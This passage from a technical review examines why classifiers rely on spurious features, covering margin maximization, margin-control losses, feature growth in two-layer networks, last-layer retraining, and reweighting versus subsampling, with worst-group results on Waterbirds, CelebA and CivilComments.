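and *B* is large enough. Ordinary logistic regression can therefore prefer the spurious feature on a dataset that it lacks the capacity to memorize.

### The capacity to fit the exceptions

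The theorem compares the number of dimensions with the number of minority examples. The total number of examples matters only through a logarithm and the requirement that the minority make up less than a tenth of the data. This is consistent with the overparameterization account, because an overparameterized model can memorize the whole training set, including the minority, but a model that relies on the spurious attribute only needs enough capacity to memorize the examples that the attribute misclassifies.

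On Waterbirds, a linear model with 1,000 features could not fit arbitrary labels for the whole training set, but it could probably fit them for the 240 minority images. The best small model in the 2020 random-feature experiment had 90 features, fewer than the number of minority images. This result is consistent with this account but supports it only weakly, because the experiment used reweighting and its core features were far from perfect.

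The theorem gives no practical threshold. The constants in the proof put $C_1$ at about 5.6 million. For the demonstration with 1,000 examples, about 100 of them in the minority, the theorem would require about 4.5 billion dimensions instead of 300. Even with a single minority example, the corollary applies only to datasets of more than 100 million examples.

The demonstration is also a questionable example of margin maximization. With 100 minority examples and 298 noise features, the construction has a squared norm of about 1.35, which is more than is needed when using the core feature alone. Approximately solving the max-margin problem for data of this size produces a classifier whose margin comes almost entirely from the core feature. The trained classifier was therefore probably still far from the max-margin solution after 50,000 passes. Its errors look more like the result of slow convergence,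 as with statistical skew, made worse by a spurious feature ten times as large as the core feature.

The general claim still seems right at ordinary sizes. With 20 minority examples out of 1,000 and 800 dimensions, the construction has a squared norm of about 0.11. The same approximate calculation gives a max-margin classifier in which the spurious feature contributes several times as much as the core feature, even though the model has fewer parameters than examples.

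A classifier can use the spurious feature a little without making errors. In another run, with 200 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the classifier gave the spurious feature some weight but had 100% test accuracy. Puli and colleagues raise this as an objection to the geometric-skew theorem, which bounds the spurious weight on its own, not relative to the core weight.

### Requiring equal margins

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature has the same margin on every example. The max-margin classifier only needs a margin of at least 1 on each example, so its margins can differ between examples. Theorem 2 states that if *d* < *n* and a linear classifier has exactly the same margin *b* > 0 on every training example, then with probability 1 its core weight is *b* and all its other weights are zero.

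This is because equal margins impose *n* equations on *d* weights. Putting weight only on the core feature satisfies them all. As long as the training data include both majority and minority examples, no other solution exists, because the noise is random and there are more equations than weights.

The logistic loss does not favor equal margins, since it keeps falling as any margin grows. Puli and colleagues therefore tested four losses that rise again once a margin is too large, which they call margin control. The simplest, known as spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared output:

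$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2$$

With *λ* = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18, so training pushes every margin toward that value. Another version uses a penalty that grows only logarithmically for large outputs. The remaining two transform the margin before applying the logistic loss, so that the loss rises once the margin passes some point.

On the task with 300 dimensions, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes. The data and the model were the same as before, so the change of loss must explain the difference. But the new losses also change how fast training converges. Their minimum is at a finite margin, so the weights don't have to keep growing and gradient descent can converge quickly. The experiment therefore shows that the logistic loss caused the errors, but not whether they came from its max-margin limit or from its slow approach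 to that limit.

A two-layer network with 200 hidden units gave similar results on 3,000 examples with *d* = 100. Its accuracy was below 40% with the logistic loss and 100% with margin control. However, the network has more than 20,000 weights, so these results are not evidence about models with fewer parameters than examples.

### Results on images and comments

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and a BERT model on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not. The spurious attribute in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. Training used no group labels with any of the losses. To choose between trained models, Puli and colleagues used group labels in the validation data in one setting and only accuracy averaged over the classes in the other. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in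 percent, with the range across the four margin-control losses.

| Dataset | Group labels for choosing the model | ERM | Margin control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 |
| CelebA | No | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

Every margin-control loss did better than ERM in every row, but each average comes from only two runs, and the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 9.4 points when group labels were available. Margin control also had more settings to tune. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for ERM on each dataset, while spectral decoupling had an additional 12 combinations of class-specific targets on the image datasets.

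Those targets could explain part of the gain. In all three datasets, more than 75% of the examples belong to one class, and Puli and colleagues adjusted the losses for each class to keep the model from favoring the common one. The losses therefore encourage equal margins within a class, and may also correct for the imbalance between classes. Comparing against ERM with similar class-specific settings would have been more informative.

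The core feature does not quite predict the label perfectly on these datasets either. When Puli and colleagues trained a margin-control model on a CelebA subset with groups of equal size, its worst-group accuracy was 89%, and many of its apparent errors were photographs whose hair color was mislabeled.

ERM's results on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing and so imitate margin control. Consistent with this, the best ERM run had similar losses on the majority and minority. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) also found that large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations across many datasets. But they emphasize a different mechanism,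 in which the network makes confident mistakes on minority examples during training.

### When equal margins are not enough

Theorem 2 does not cover the networks in these experiments, because they have more parameters than examples. In this setting, many classifiers give every training example the same margin. One of them can ignore the core feature and use noise to give every example a margin of 1. Equal margins therefore no longer rule out memorization, and something else must determine which solution training finds.

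The max-margin classifier can itself be one of these equal-margin solutions. According to *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020), the max-margin classifier in a sufficiently overparameterized linear model usually gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) gives a precise condition for this, based on the smallest-norm classifier that outputs exactly the labels of all examples but one. If the left-out example has a margin below 1 under that classifier, whichever example is left out, the max-margin classifier has equal margins on the full dataset. It is then also the equal-margin classifier with the smallest norm.

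Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-margin solution is not unique in this case. They used a weight penalty in all their image and text experiments, and they take the gains as a sign that choosing among equal-margin solutions this way helps. For a linear model with enough parameters, however, that choice gives the max-margin classifier again, so the theory does not explain why margin control helped these networks.

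Controlling margins can also fail when the core feature is imperfect. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks on clustered data in which the majority has larger clusters. They proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one from training with squared error, which can still favor the majority's features.

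In their model, if the cluster means are at right angles and have length 1, the weight along the direction of a cluster with a share *π* of the data has size

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters, taken here to be the same for all of them. With a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98.

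Lim and colleagues conclude that margin maximization is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features, which is compatible with Theorem 2. In the data model of Puli and colleagues, the core feature can reduce the squared error to zero, so for *d* < *n* the squared-error solution uses only that feature. But when examples vary within their clusters, no linear classifier can give them all the same margin, and the larger clusters have more influence on the squared-error solution.

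## How core and spurious features grow in two-layer networks

In the linear models discussed so far, the core and spurious features are fixed inputs, and training only sets how much weight each one gets. A neural network also has to learn its features, and it may fit the training data before it has learned the core feature.

### Margin maximization in nonlinear networks

For full networks, the closest counterpart to the theorem of Soudry and colleagues comes from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant *c* multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed *L*. An *L*-layer network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, has this property as long as its neurons have no constant terms. Larger weights alone would increase every margin, so Lyu and Li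 divide the smallest training margin by a power of the norm:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n \, y_n f(\theta; x_n)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

where *θ* stands for all the weights. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases, and the gap between the two versions shrinks to zero.

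Any direction the weights converge to also satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimizing the weight norm while keeping every margin at least 1. Only the max-margin solution meets these conditions for a linear classifier, but for a nonlinear network they are necessary and not sufficient for the maximum margin, so training may end at a smaller margin than the network could reach. The normalized margin also grows slowly. In one experiment on handwritten digits, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes over the data and still rising.

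Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach a global maximum of the margin. Their theorem assumes that the direction of the weights converges, gives no rate, and covers ReLU networks only under further assumptions. It also uses a different norm, the variation norm, which is roughly the total size of the neurons needed to build the classifier. This norm is small for classifiers that depend on a few well-chosen directions in the input. Training only the output layer, with a random first layer held fixed, instead gives a max-margin classifier on fixed features, as in the 2020 Waterbirds experiment with random features.

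Neither paper considers groups, but the shortcut argument behind geometric skew also applies to the variation norm, because it only requires the norm of a sum to be no larger than the sum of the norms. These theorems don't establish whether real images produce a geometric skew in this norm. They also describe the end of training, while the features available by then depend a lot on how training began.

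### The growth of one neuron's alignment

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyzed the beginning in a model where the calculation is short. Each input consists of three patches in random order. The core patch is $\beta_c\, y\, v_c$, the spurious patch is $\beta_s\, a\, v_s$, and the third patch $\xi$ is random noise. The vectors $v_c$ and $v_s$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the two features. The network is

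$$f(x) = \sum_{j} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \langle w_j, x^{(k)} \rangle^3$$

Each neuron *j* takes the dot product of its weights $w_j$ with every patch and cubes the results, and the network adds everything up. Let $c_j = \langle w_j, v_c\rangle$ and $s_j = \langle w_j, v_s\rangle$ be the neuron's alignments with the two features. The margin of an example is then

$$y f(x) = \sum_j \left( \beta_c^3 c_j^3 \pm \beta_s^3 s_j^3 + y \langle w_j, \xi\rangle^3 \right)$$

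with a plus sign for majority examples and a minus sign for minority ones.

Increasing $c_j$ slightly raises the margin at a rate of $3\beta_c^3 c_j^2$. For $s_j$ the rate is $3\beta_s^3 s_j^2$ on the majority and the negative of that on the minority. Gradient descent on the logistic loss multiplies these rates by the example's influence, $1/(1+e^m)$ for a margin *m*. Small starting weights make all margins nearly zero, so every example begins with an influence of about 1/2. Averaging over the data, with a fraction *p* in the majority, gives

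$$\frac{dc_j}{dt} \approx \frac{3}{2}\,\beta_c^3\, c_j^2, \qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt} \approx \frac{3}{2}\,\beta_s^3\,(2p-1)\, s_j^2$$

This ignores the noise, which matters little as long as the neurons barely respond to it.

The factor 2*p* - 1 is the same as in the linear model. The square is new, and it makes growth feed on itself. An alignment *x* that grows at the rate $Ax^2$ from a positive starting value $x_0$ follows

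$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - A\,x_0\,t}$$

A positive alignment barely changes for a long time, then grows sharply as *t* approaches $1/(A x_0)$. A negative alignment shrinks toward zero and stalls there. Strength has more effect than imbalance, because doubling a feature's strength multiplies its growth rate by eight. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, it grows faster whenever the majority group makes up more than about 56% of the data.

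The KKT conditions guarantee little here. The cubic network is homogeneous with *L* = 3, so Lyu and Li's theorem applies once the network fits the data. But because of the square, a neuron with a core alignment of exactly zero gets no push toward the core feature. If the noise has no component along $v_c$, a network that fits the majority with the spurious feature and the minority with noise can therefore satisfy the conditions without using the core feature, even if fitting the data with the core feature would require much smaller weights.

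### Which feature takes off first

In their synthetic experiments, Deng and colleagues used a core strength of 0.2, a spurious strength of 1 and a majority of 98%. The spurious rate constant is then 1.5 × 0.96 = 1.44, which is 120 times the core rate constant of 1.5 × 0.008 = 0.012. If a neuron starts with an alignment of 0.1 with both features, its alignment with the spurious feature reaches 0.5 at *t* = 5.6, when its alignment with the core feature has grown by less than 1%. The table compares this with other settings, always with a spurious strength of 1.

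| Core strength | Majority fraction | First to reach 0.5 | Time | Other feature's alignment then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | Spurious | 5.6 | 0.101 |
| 0.2 | 60% | Spurious | 26.7 | 0.103 |
| 0.9 | 98% | Spurious | 5.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 75% | Core | 7.3 | 0.22 |

Making the groups more balanced slows the spurious feature's growth, but the spurious feature still grows faster than a weak core feature. When the two features have similar strengths, the gap between them is much smaller, and random differences between their initial alignments can reverse the order in individual neurons.

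The growing spurious alignment then slows the core feature. As the alignment grows, majority margins rise and minority margins fall, until the few minority examples reduce the alignment as strongly as the many majority examples increase it. For a 98% majority, and with the core feature and noise still negligible, this happens at margins of about 3.9 and -3.9. By then the average influence of the examples has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.04, so the core feature grows 13 times more slowly and its takeoff moves from about *t* = 830 to about *t* = 10,600. If the network meanwhile memorizes the minority examples through the noise patches, they lose influence too, and the core feature grows even more slowly.

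### What Deng and colleagues proved and tested

Their Theorem 2.2 makes the first part of this precise. For random starting weights of size $\sigma_0$ and a step size of *η*, after

$$T_0 = \tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\,\beta_s^3\,\sigma_0}\right)$$

steps, the largest spurious alignment is at least of order $1/\beta_s$, while the largest core alignment is still of order $\sigma_0$, where it started. (The tilde hides logarithmic factors.) The authors conclude that the network predicts the spurious attribute for every example, which would make its worst-group accuracy zero.

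The proof requires the core strength to be very small compared with the spurious strength. Deng and colleagues state the condition more loosely, as $\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3(2p-1)$, but in the third row of the table the core alignment more than doubles even though that condition holds. They also assume, following earlier work on similar networks, that no neuron's response to the noise in the majority examples grows beyond its initial scale. The theorem therefore does not cover memorization and applies only before the network fits the majority well.

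The experiments support the main prediction. On 10,000 synthetic training examples, a network with 40 neurons trained by ERM to convergence had a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an overall accuracy of 97.7%, about the majority's share of the data. With the strengths of the core and spurious features swapped and the 98% majority unchanged, ERM learned the core feature. This is good evidence that, in this model, imbalance is harmful only when the spurious feature is strong.

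The theory also suggests a remedy. In balanced data 2*p* - 1 is zero, so the spurious feature gets no initial push. Progressive data expansion, a method from Deng and colleagues, first trains on a small balanced subset and then adds the remaining examples a few at a time. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on the synthetic data, compared with 74.2% when all remaining examples were added at once. Deng and colleagues attribute the benefit to momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps pushing the network toward the core feature. But resetting the momentum after the balanced stage reduced the synthetic result only slightly, to 92.5%. On Waterbirds they report a quick decline after a reset, so momentum may matter more there.

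### Models in which both features grow

The extreme lead of the spurious feature depends on the cubic activation. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied wide two-layer networks with more common activations, trained with squared error. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. Their Theorem 4.1 states that each feature's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to time. For two equally large classes, the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution is approximately

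$$(2p-1)\,\frac{\|v_s\|^2}{\|v_c\|^2}$$

This is 24 with the strengths from the synthetic experiment. The spurious feature still dominates, but the core feature also grows from the first step.

The network's output therefore separates majority from minority examples early in training, because the spurious feature moves them in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues use this separation to find the groups without group labels. In their experiment with colored digits, a small convolutional network relied almost entirely on color up to the second pass over the data.

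A second theorem covers a slightly later time and depends on noise. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the spread of the noise along each feature divided by that feature's length. If the classes are balanced and the minority's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, the core feature contributes at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

to the output on a majority example, where the labels are +1 and -1. If the spurious feature is ten times cleaner, the bound is 0.14. If the two are equally clean, the bound exceeds 1 and places no useful limit on the core feature. This resembles the spurious-core information ratio from the 2020 synthetic experiment, but memorization has no part in it. The theorem requires more examples than input dimensions, so the linear model that the network imitates at this stage could not fit arbitrary labels for the whole training set.

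In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the two features equal strength and let each sometimes disagree with the label. In one of their settings, the core feature is wrong for 25% of examples, and the spurious feature is wrong for 10% in one training environment and 20% in another. With the environments weighted equally, the initial growth rates are proportional to 1 - 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the core feature and 1 - 2 × 0.15 = 0.7 for the spurious one. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, in a network with a linear activation, ERM learns both features and the spurious one gains more at every step.

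Chen and colleagues represent memorization explicitly by writing each neuron's weights as a combination of the two features and the noise vector of every training example. The noise terms resemble the noise weights in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues. But the theorem compares only the features and assumes a suitable noise level, so it doesn't show how memorizing the exceptions would change the balance between them. They also found that a widely used training penalty meant to favor core features rarely produces new ones, so later training with that penalty helps little if ERM has learned the core feature poorly.

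### Separate subnetworks

These theories differ on whether the core feature is nearly absent or only lags behind the spurious one. Experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024) varied the strength of the spurious correlation and the complexity of the spurious feature relative to the core one. A stronger correlation or a simpler spurious feature slowed the learning of the core feature, which is consistent with well-fitted majority examples losing their influence. The network learned the two features in separate subnetworks and retained the spurious one even after it had fully learned the core one. The paper supports these findings with an analysis of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where the features are XOR functions (whether two bits differ).

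The results also count against methods that look for minority examples in the first few passes over the data. These methods depend on the network learning the spurious feature first, but the phases in which it learns the two features do not always separate. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) also find that learning of the core feature slows and that the spurious feature persists. In a network with a small input and a clean rule, the core feature seems to grow slowly rather than not at all, at least when the correlation is not too strong.

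### Retraining only the last layer

If a trained network contains both features, its errors on the minority may come from the final layer, which combines them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derived a formula for the worst-group error that makes this concrete. Let *C* be how far the classifier's average output moves when the class changes but the background does not, and *S* how far it moves when only the background changes, both measured in standard deviations of the output. In the usual case where the minority does worst,

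$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S - C}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With *S* = 3 and *C* = 2, the error is 69%. A final layer that kept the same *C* but ignored the background would have an error of 16% on the same features. The formula describes a network's output on new examples and does not explain how its features arose, but it shows how much a change to one layer could achieve.

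*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the corresponding experiment, which trains a network with ERM, freezes all but the last layer, and retrains that layer on group-balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent from the comparison by Deng and colleagues, who ran ERM and group DRO themselves and took the retraining results from earlier reports.

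| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Last layer retrained on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 58.0 |
| Last layer retrained on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |

With validation data, changing one layer did better on all three datasets than training the whole network with group DRO. It lowered average accuracy somewhat, to 94.2% on Waterbirds compared with 97.1% for ERM. The frozen layers must have contained enough information about the birds to classify over 90% of the worst group correctly. Deng and colleagues' theorem describes a network whose core alignments are no larger than at the start, which would probably give a new last layer little more than random features. The evidence from images therefore fits Chen and colleagues' account better.

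Retraining on balanced groups also removes the network's bias toward the more common hair class, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the gain on CelebA. Removing this bias would improve accuracy on blond men even if the features were no better than before.

Retraining on the training data didn't help on CivilComments, and on CelebA it helped less than retraining on the validation data. Memorization may explain this difference between the two retraining rows. A new last layer can classify memorized training examples correctly using the same details, but on validation examples it has to rely on features that generalize. However, the validation data also include minority examples that the network has never seen, which would help even without memorization.

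Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks to compare the features learned by different training methods in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On several image and text tasks, features from ERM were highly competitive with those from methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy. Much of the benefit of those methods may therefore come from the last layer. Architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality, while strong regularization was not necessary.

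These experiments provide limited evidence about how features grow because the networks in the table were pretrained on large collections of other data, whereas the theorems start from random weights. A pretrained image network may already recognize birds before it is trained on Waterbirds, in which case ERM only has to preserve that ability. Successful retraining therefore shows that the network had the core feature but underused it, not that it learned the feature through ERM on the biased data.

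## Reweighting and subsampling when the model fits every example

Last-layer retraining used data with equal numbers of examples in every group. Discarding majority examples produces this balance, and it can work much better than reweighting when a model fits every training example. Reweighting makes the groups count equally without discarding any data, but in such a model the group weights gradually lose their effect.

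### Why group weights lose their effect

The max-margin problem has one constraint for each training example, and none of them includes the group weights. Giving an example a larger weight is like duplicating it, and duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier. Sagawa and colleagues point out that logistic regression on separable data therefore converges to the same classifier with or without reweighting.

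Group weights affect training while margins are small, so reweighting can correct a statistical skew but not a geometric one. On the four-point dataset, balanced group weights make the majority and minority margins grow at the same rate, so the classifier's weight on the spurious feature stays at zero throughout training. In the example with 1,000 points and a noisy core feature, the max-margin classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature, whatever the group weights are.

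### Networks trained with very unequal weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of the weights also fades in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes over the data, the share of test images it labeled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

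The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point.

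The effect of the weights took a long time to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, a task for which people usually stop training after three or four passes through the data. With the more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 passes to settle. People probably stop training many practical networks while the weights still affect the predictions. A residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes, but the effect vanished when they removed the normalization. They could not identify the reason.

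Removing examples had a more lasting effect than reweighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and giving the smaller class a proportionally larger weight did not correct this. These experiments show that the influence of weights fades in networks, but they varied only the balance between classes and had no spurious attribute, so they did not test how this affects a minority group.

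### Weights that change during training

Group DRO adjusts its group weights as training proceeds, raising them for groups with a high loss, so one might expect it to avoid this problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied every method that minimizes a loss of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

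where the weight $q_i^{(t)}$ of example *i* can change at every step *t*. ERM, ordinary reweighting and group DRO all belong to this class, which they call generalized reweighting.

When a linear model is trained with squared error, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of every training input to the model's weights, and the example weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the starting weights, makes the model output every label exactly. Any method in the class that reaches zero training error from the same starting point must therefore end at those weights. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same model.

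A similar result has been proved for linear models with the logistic loss. If the weight of every example settles at some positive value, training approaches the max-margin classifier. For networks trained with squared error, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network on any new input become nearly identical as the width grows.

The network theorem applies only to networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models in their weights. It does not extend to the logistic loss without regularization, because the weights then grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. All of these results assume that training continues indefinitely, and strong regularization or early stopping can change the outcome.

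### A loss with a longer tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They replace it with a loss that shrinks more slowly at large margins:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{left}}(m) & \text{if } m < \beta \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[m - (\beta - 1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

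Here *α* is positive, *β* is the margin at which the tail begins, and $\ell_{\text{left}}$ can be any decreasing loss that joins the tail smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex. On separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps then converges to the direction

$$\hat{w}_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|w\|=1} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\omega_i}{(y_i\, w \cdot x_i)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) > 0 \;\text{ for all } i$$

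The solution now depends on each example's weight $\omega_i$. With an exponential tail, extra weight is equivalent to lowering the margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as margins grow. With a polynomial tail, it is equivalent to dividing the margin by a fixed factor, so the effect persists. For $\alpha = 1$, an example with a weight of 100 has as much influence late in training as an unweighted example with a tenth of its margin.

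On the four-point dataset with *α* = 1, the ratio of the majority margin to the minority margin approaches the cube root of the ratio of the two groups' total weights. Giving the groups equal total weight makes the margins equal, so the classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature. Without group weights, a 90% majority has nine times the minority's total weight and ends up with about 2.1 times its margin. The spurious weight then stays at 35% of the core weight, whereas under the logistic loss it would slowly become negligible. The new loss can therefore do more harm than the logistic loss when used without group weights.

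Wang and colleagues proved that the new loss can outperform the max-margin classifier when classes are imbalanced. In their model, each class is a high-dimensional cluster of points, the larger class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the smaller one, and the test set is balanced. If the imbalance is severe enough, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8, while the new loss with $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class can bring the error close to zero.

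The usual weight would be *τ*. The cube arises because the examples in this model are nearly orthogonal, so each example's margin *m* depends mostly on its own contribution to the classifier. Minimizing the weighted sum of 1/*m* for a given norm then makes each margin proportional to the cube root of the example's weight. For the smaller class to contribute as much as the larger one, each of its examples needs *τ* times the margin and so $\tau^3$ times the weight. On the four-point dataset, where all examples at a point are identical, the usual weight is correct. The right weights depend on the geometry of the data, which is hard to know in practice.

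The networks in the experiments were trained without regularization, and training continued after they reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset had ten cats for every dog. The other was 2% of the CelebA training set, with 33 images in the smallest group. The weighted version of the new loss had higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy (the standard logistic loss for networks), by as much as 9%. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 for the cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA improved accuracy further with the new loss but made little difference with cross-entropy. These accuracies are averages over balanced test sets, so they do not show how the worst group did.

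### Requiring a larger margin on the minority

A loss with an exponential tail can also favor the minority if it gives each group a different target margin. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed the following loss for an example in group *g* with margin *m*:

$$\ell_g(m) = \omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g m}\right)$$

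The usual group weight is $\omega_g$, while $\iota_g$ adds a constant in the exponent and $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin. For large margins, the loss is approximately $\omega_g e^{\iota_g} e^{-\Delta_g m}$. Changing $\omega_g$ or $\iota_g$ therefore only shifts the margin by a constant. In the limit, a linear classifier on separable data solves

$$\min_w \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge \frac{1}{\Delta_{g_i}} \;\text{ for all } i$$

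where $g_i$ is the group of example *i*. Only the multiplicative parameter remains. Setting it to 1/3 for the minority and 1 for the majority makes the required margin three times as large on the minority, which is the correction that Nagarajan and colleagues suggested for a tilted boundary.

A small $\Delta_g$ reduces a group's influence early in training. While the model's outputs are near zero, an example's influence is proportional to $\omega_g \Delta_g$, so setting $\Delta_g$ to 1/3 for the minority initially gives it a third of its normal influence. The additive parameter can compensate for this and speed up training. In experiments on small photographs from ten classes, Kini and colleagues found that the additive parameter improved results after 200 passes through the training data. After 300 passes, when the networks fitted nearly all the examples, results with and without it were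 very close.

For Waterbirds, $\Delta_g$ is the ratio of group $g$'s size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. The required margin for waterbirds on land is then about 3.5 times that for landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after 300 passes, averaged over ten runs.

| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1 | 75.2 |
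| Additive change only | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplicative change only | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both changes | 76.7 | 78.9 |

Without group DRO, the additive change gained 2 points, which is within the variation between runs, while the multiplicative change gained 7. These results fit the theory, but group DRO with ordinary cross-entropy also gained 7 points, even though its weights should have no effect in the limit. The networks were probably still some way from that limit after 300 passes. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) reports in its review of earlier work that Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis also found in 2022 that this kind of modified loss can overcome the failure of reweighting.

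### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling is equivalent to giving the discarded examples a weight of zero. The theorems about generalized reweighting don't cover it because they require every weight to remain positive. In the limit, an example with a weight of 0.001 must still have a margin of at least 1, but a discarded example no longer constrains the classifier.

Suppose we randomly discard 900 of the 950 majority points in the earlier example, leaving the 50 minority points and the noise levels unchanged. The table compares the squared norms before and after.

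| Solution | 950 majority, 50 minority | 50 majority, 50 minority |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 47 | 5 |
| Spurious feature only, with a weight of 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Noise only | 100 | 10 |

The core solution has to correct its errors on all the points, so its norm shrinks with the dataset, while the spurious solution still has to correct the same 50 minority points. With balanced groups, a classifier without the core feature does best by giving the spurious feature no weight and memorizing all 100 points. Its squared norm is then 10, twice that of the core solution.

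The smallest-norm classifier overall also gives the spurious feature almost no weight, because any weight on it would lower the margins of one half of the data as much as it raised those of the other. This classifier misclassifies about 16% of new points in every group, whereas the one trained on all 1,000 points misclassified over 80% of new minority points. Discarding fewer points would also help. With about 330 majority points, the core solution and the best spurious solution would have equal norms, although the smallest-norm classifier would still use both features.

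Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on CelebA. Subsampling left 1,387 images per group, or 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the images. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, increasing model size reduced both average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic dataset.

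The improvement comes with a higher average error than ERM on the full CelebA data, which had only 4.6%. Part of the difference probably comes from balancing the hair colors. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a network trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people is likely to predict blond hair too often. As with last-layer retraining, this balancing may also explain some of the gain on blond men.

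Later experiments support subsampling as a simple and effective method. Wang and colleagues found it a strong baseline on both of their datasets, using networks that were trained with ordinary cross-entropy and fitted all the training data. Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting also did well, which seems to contradict the theory. This is probably because they used group labels to choose among trained models, which can favor a model that the example weights still affect.

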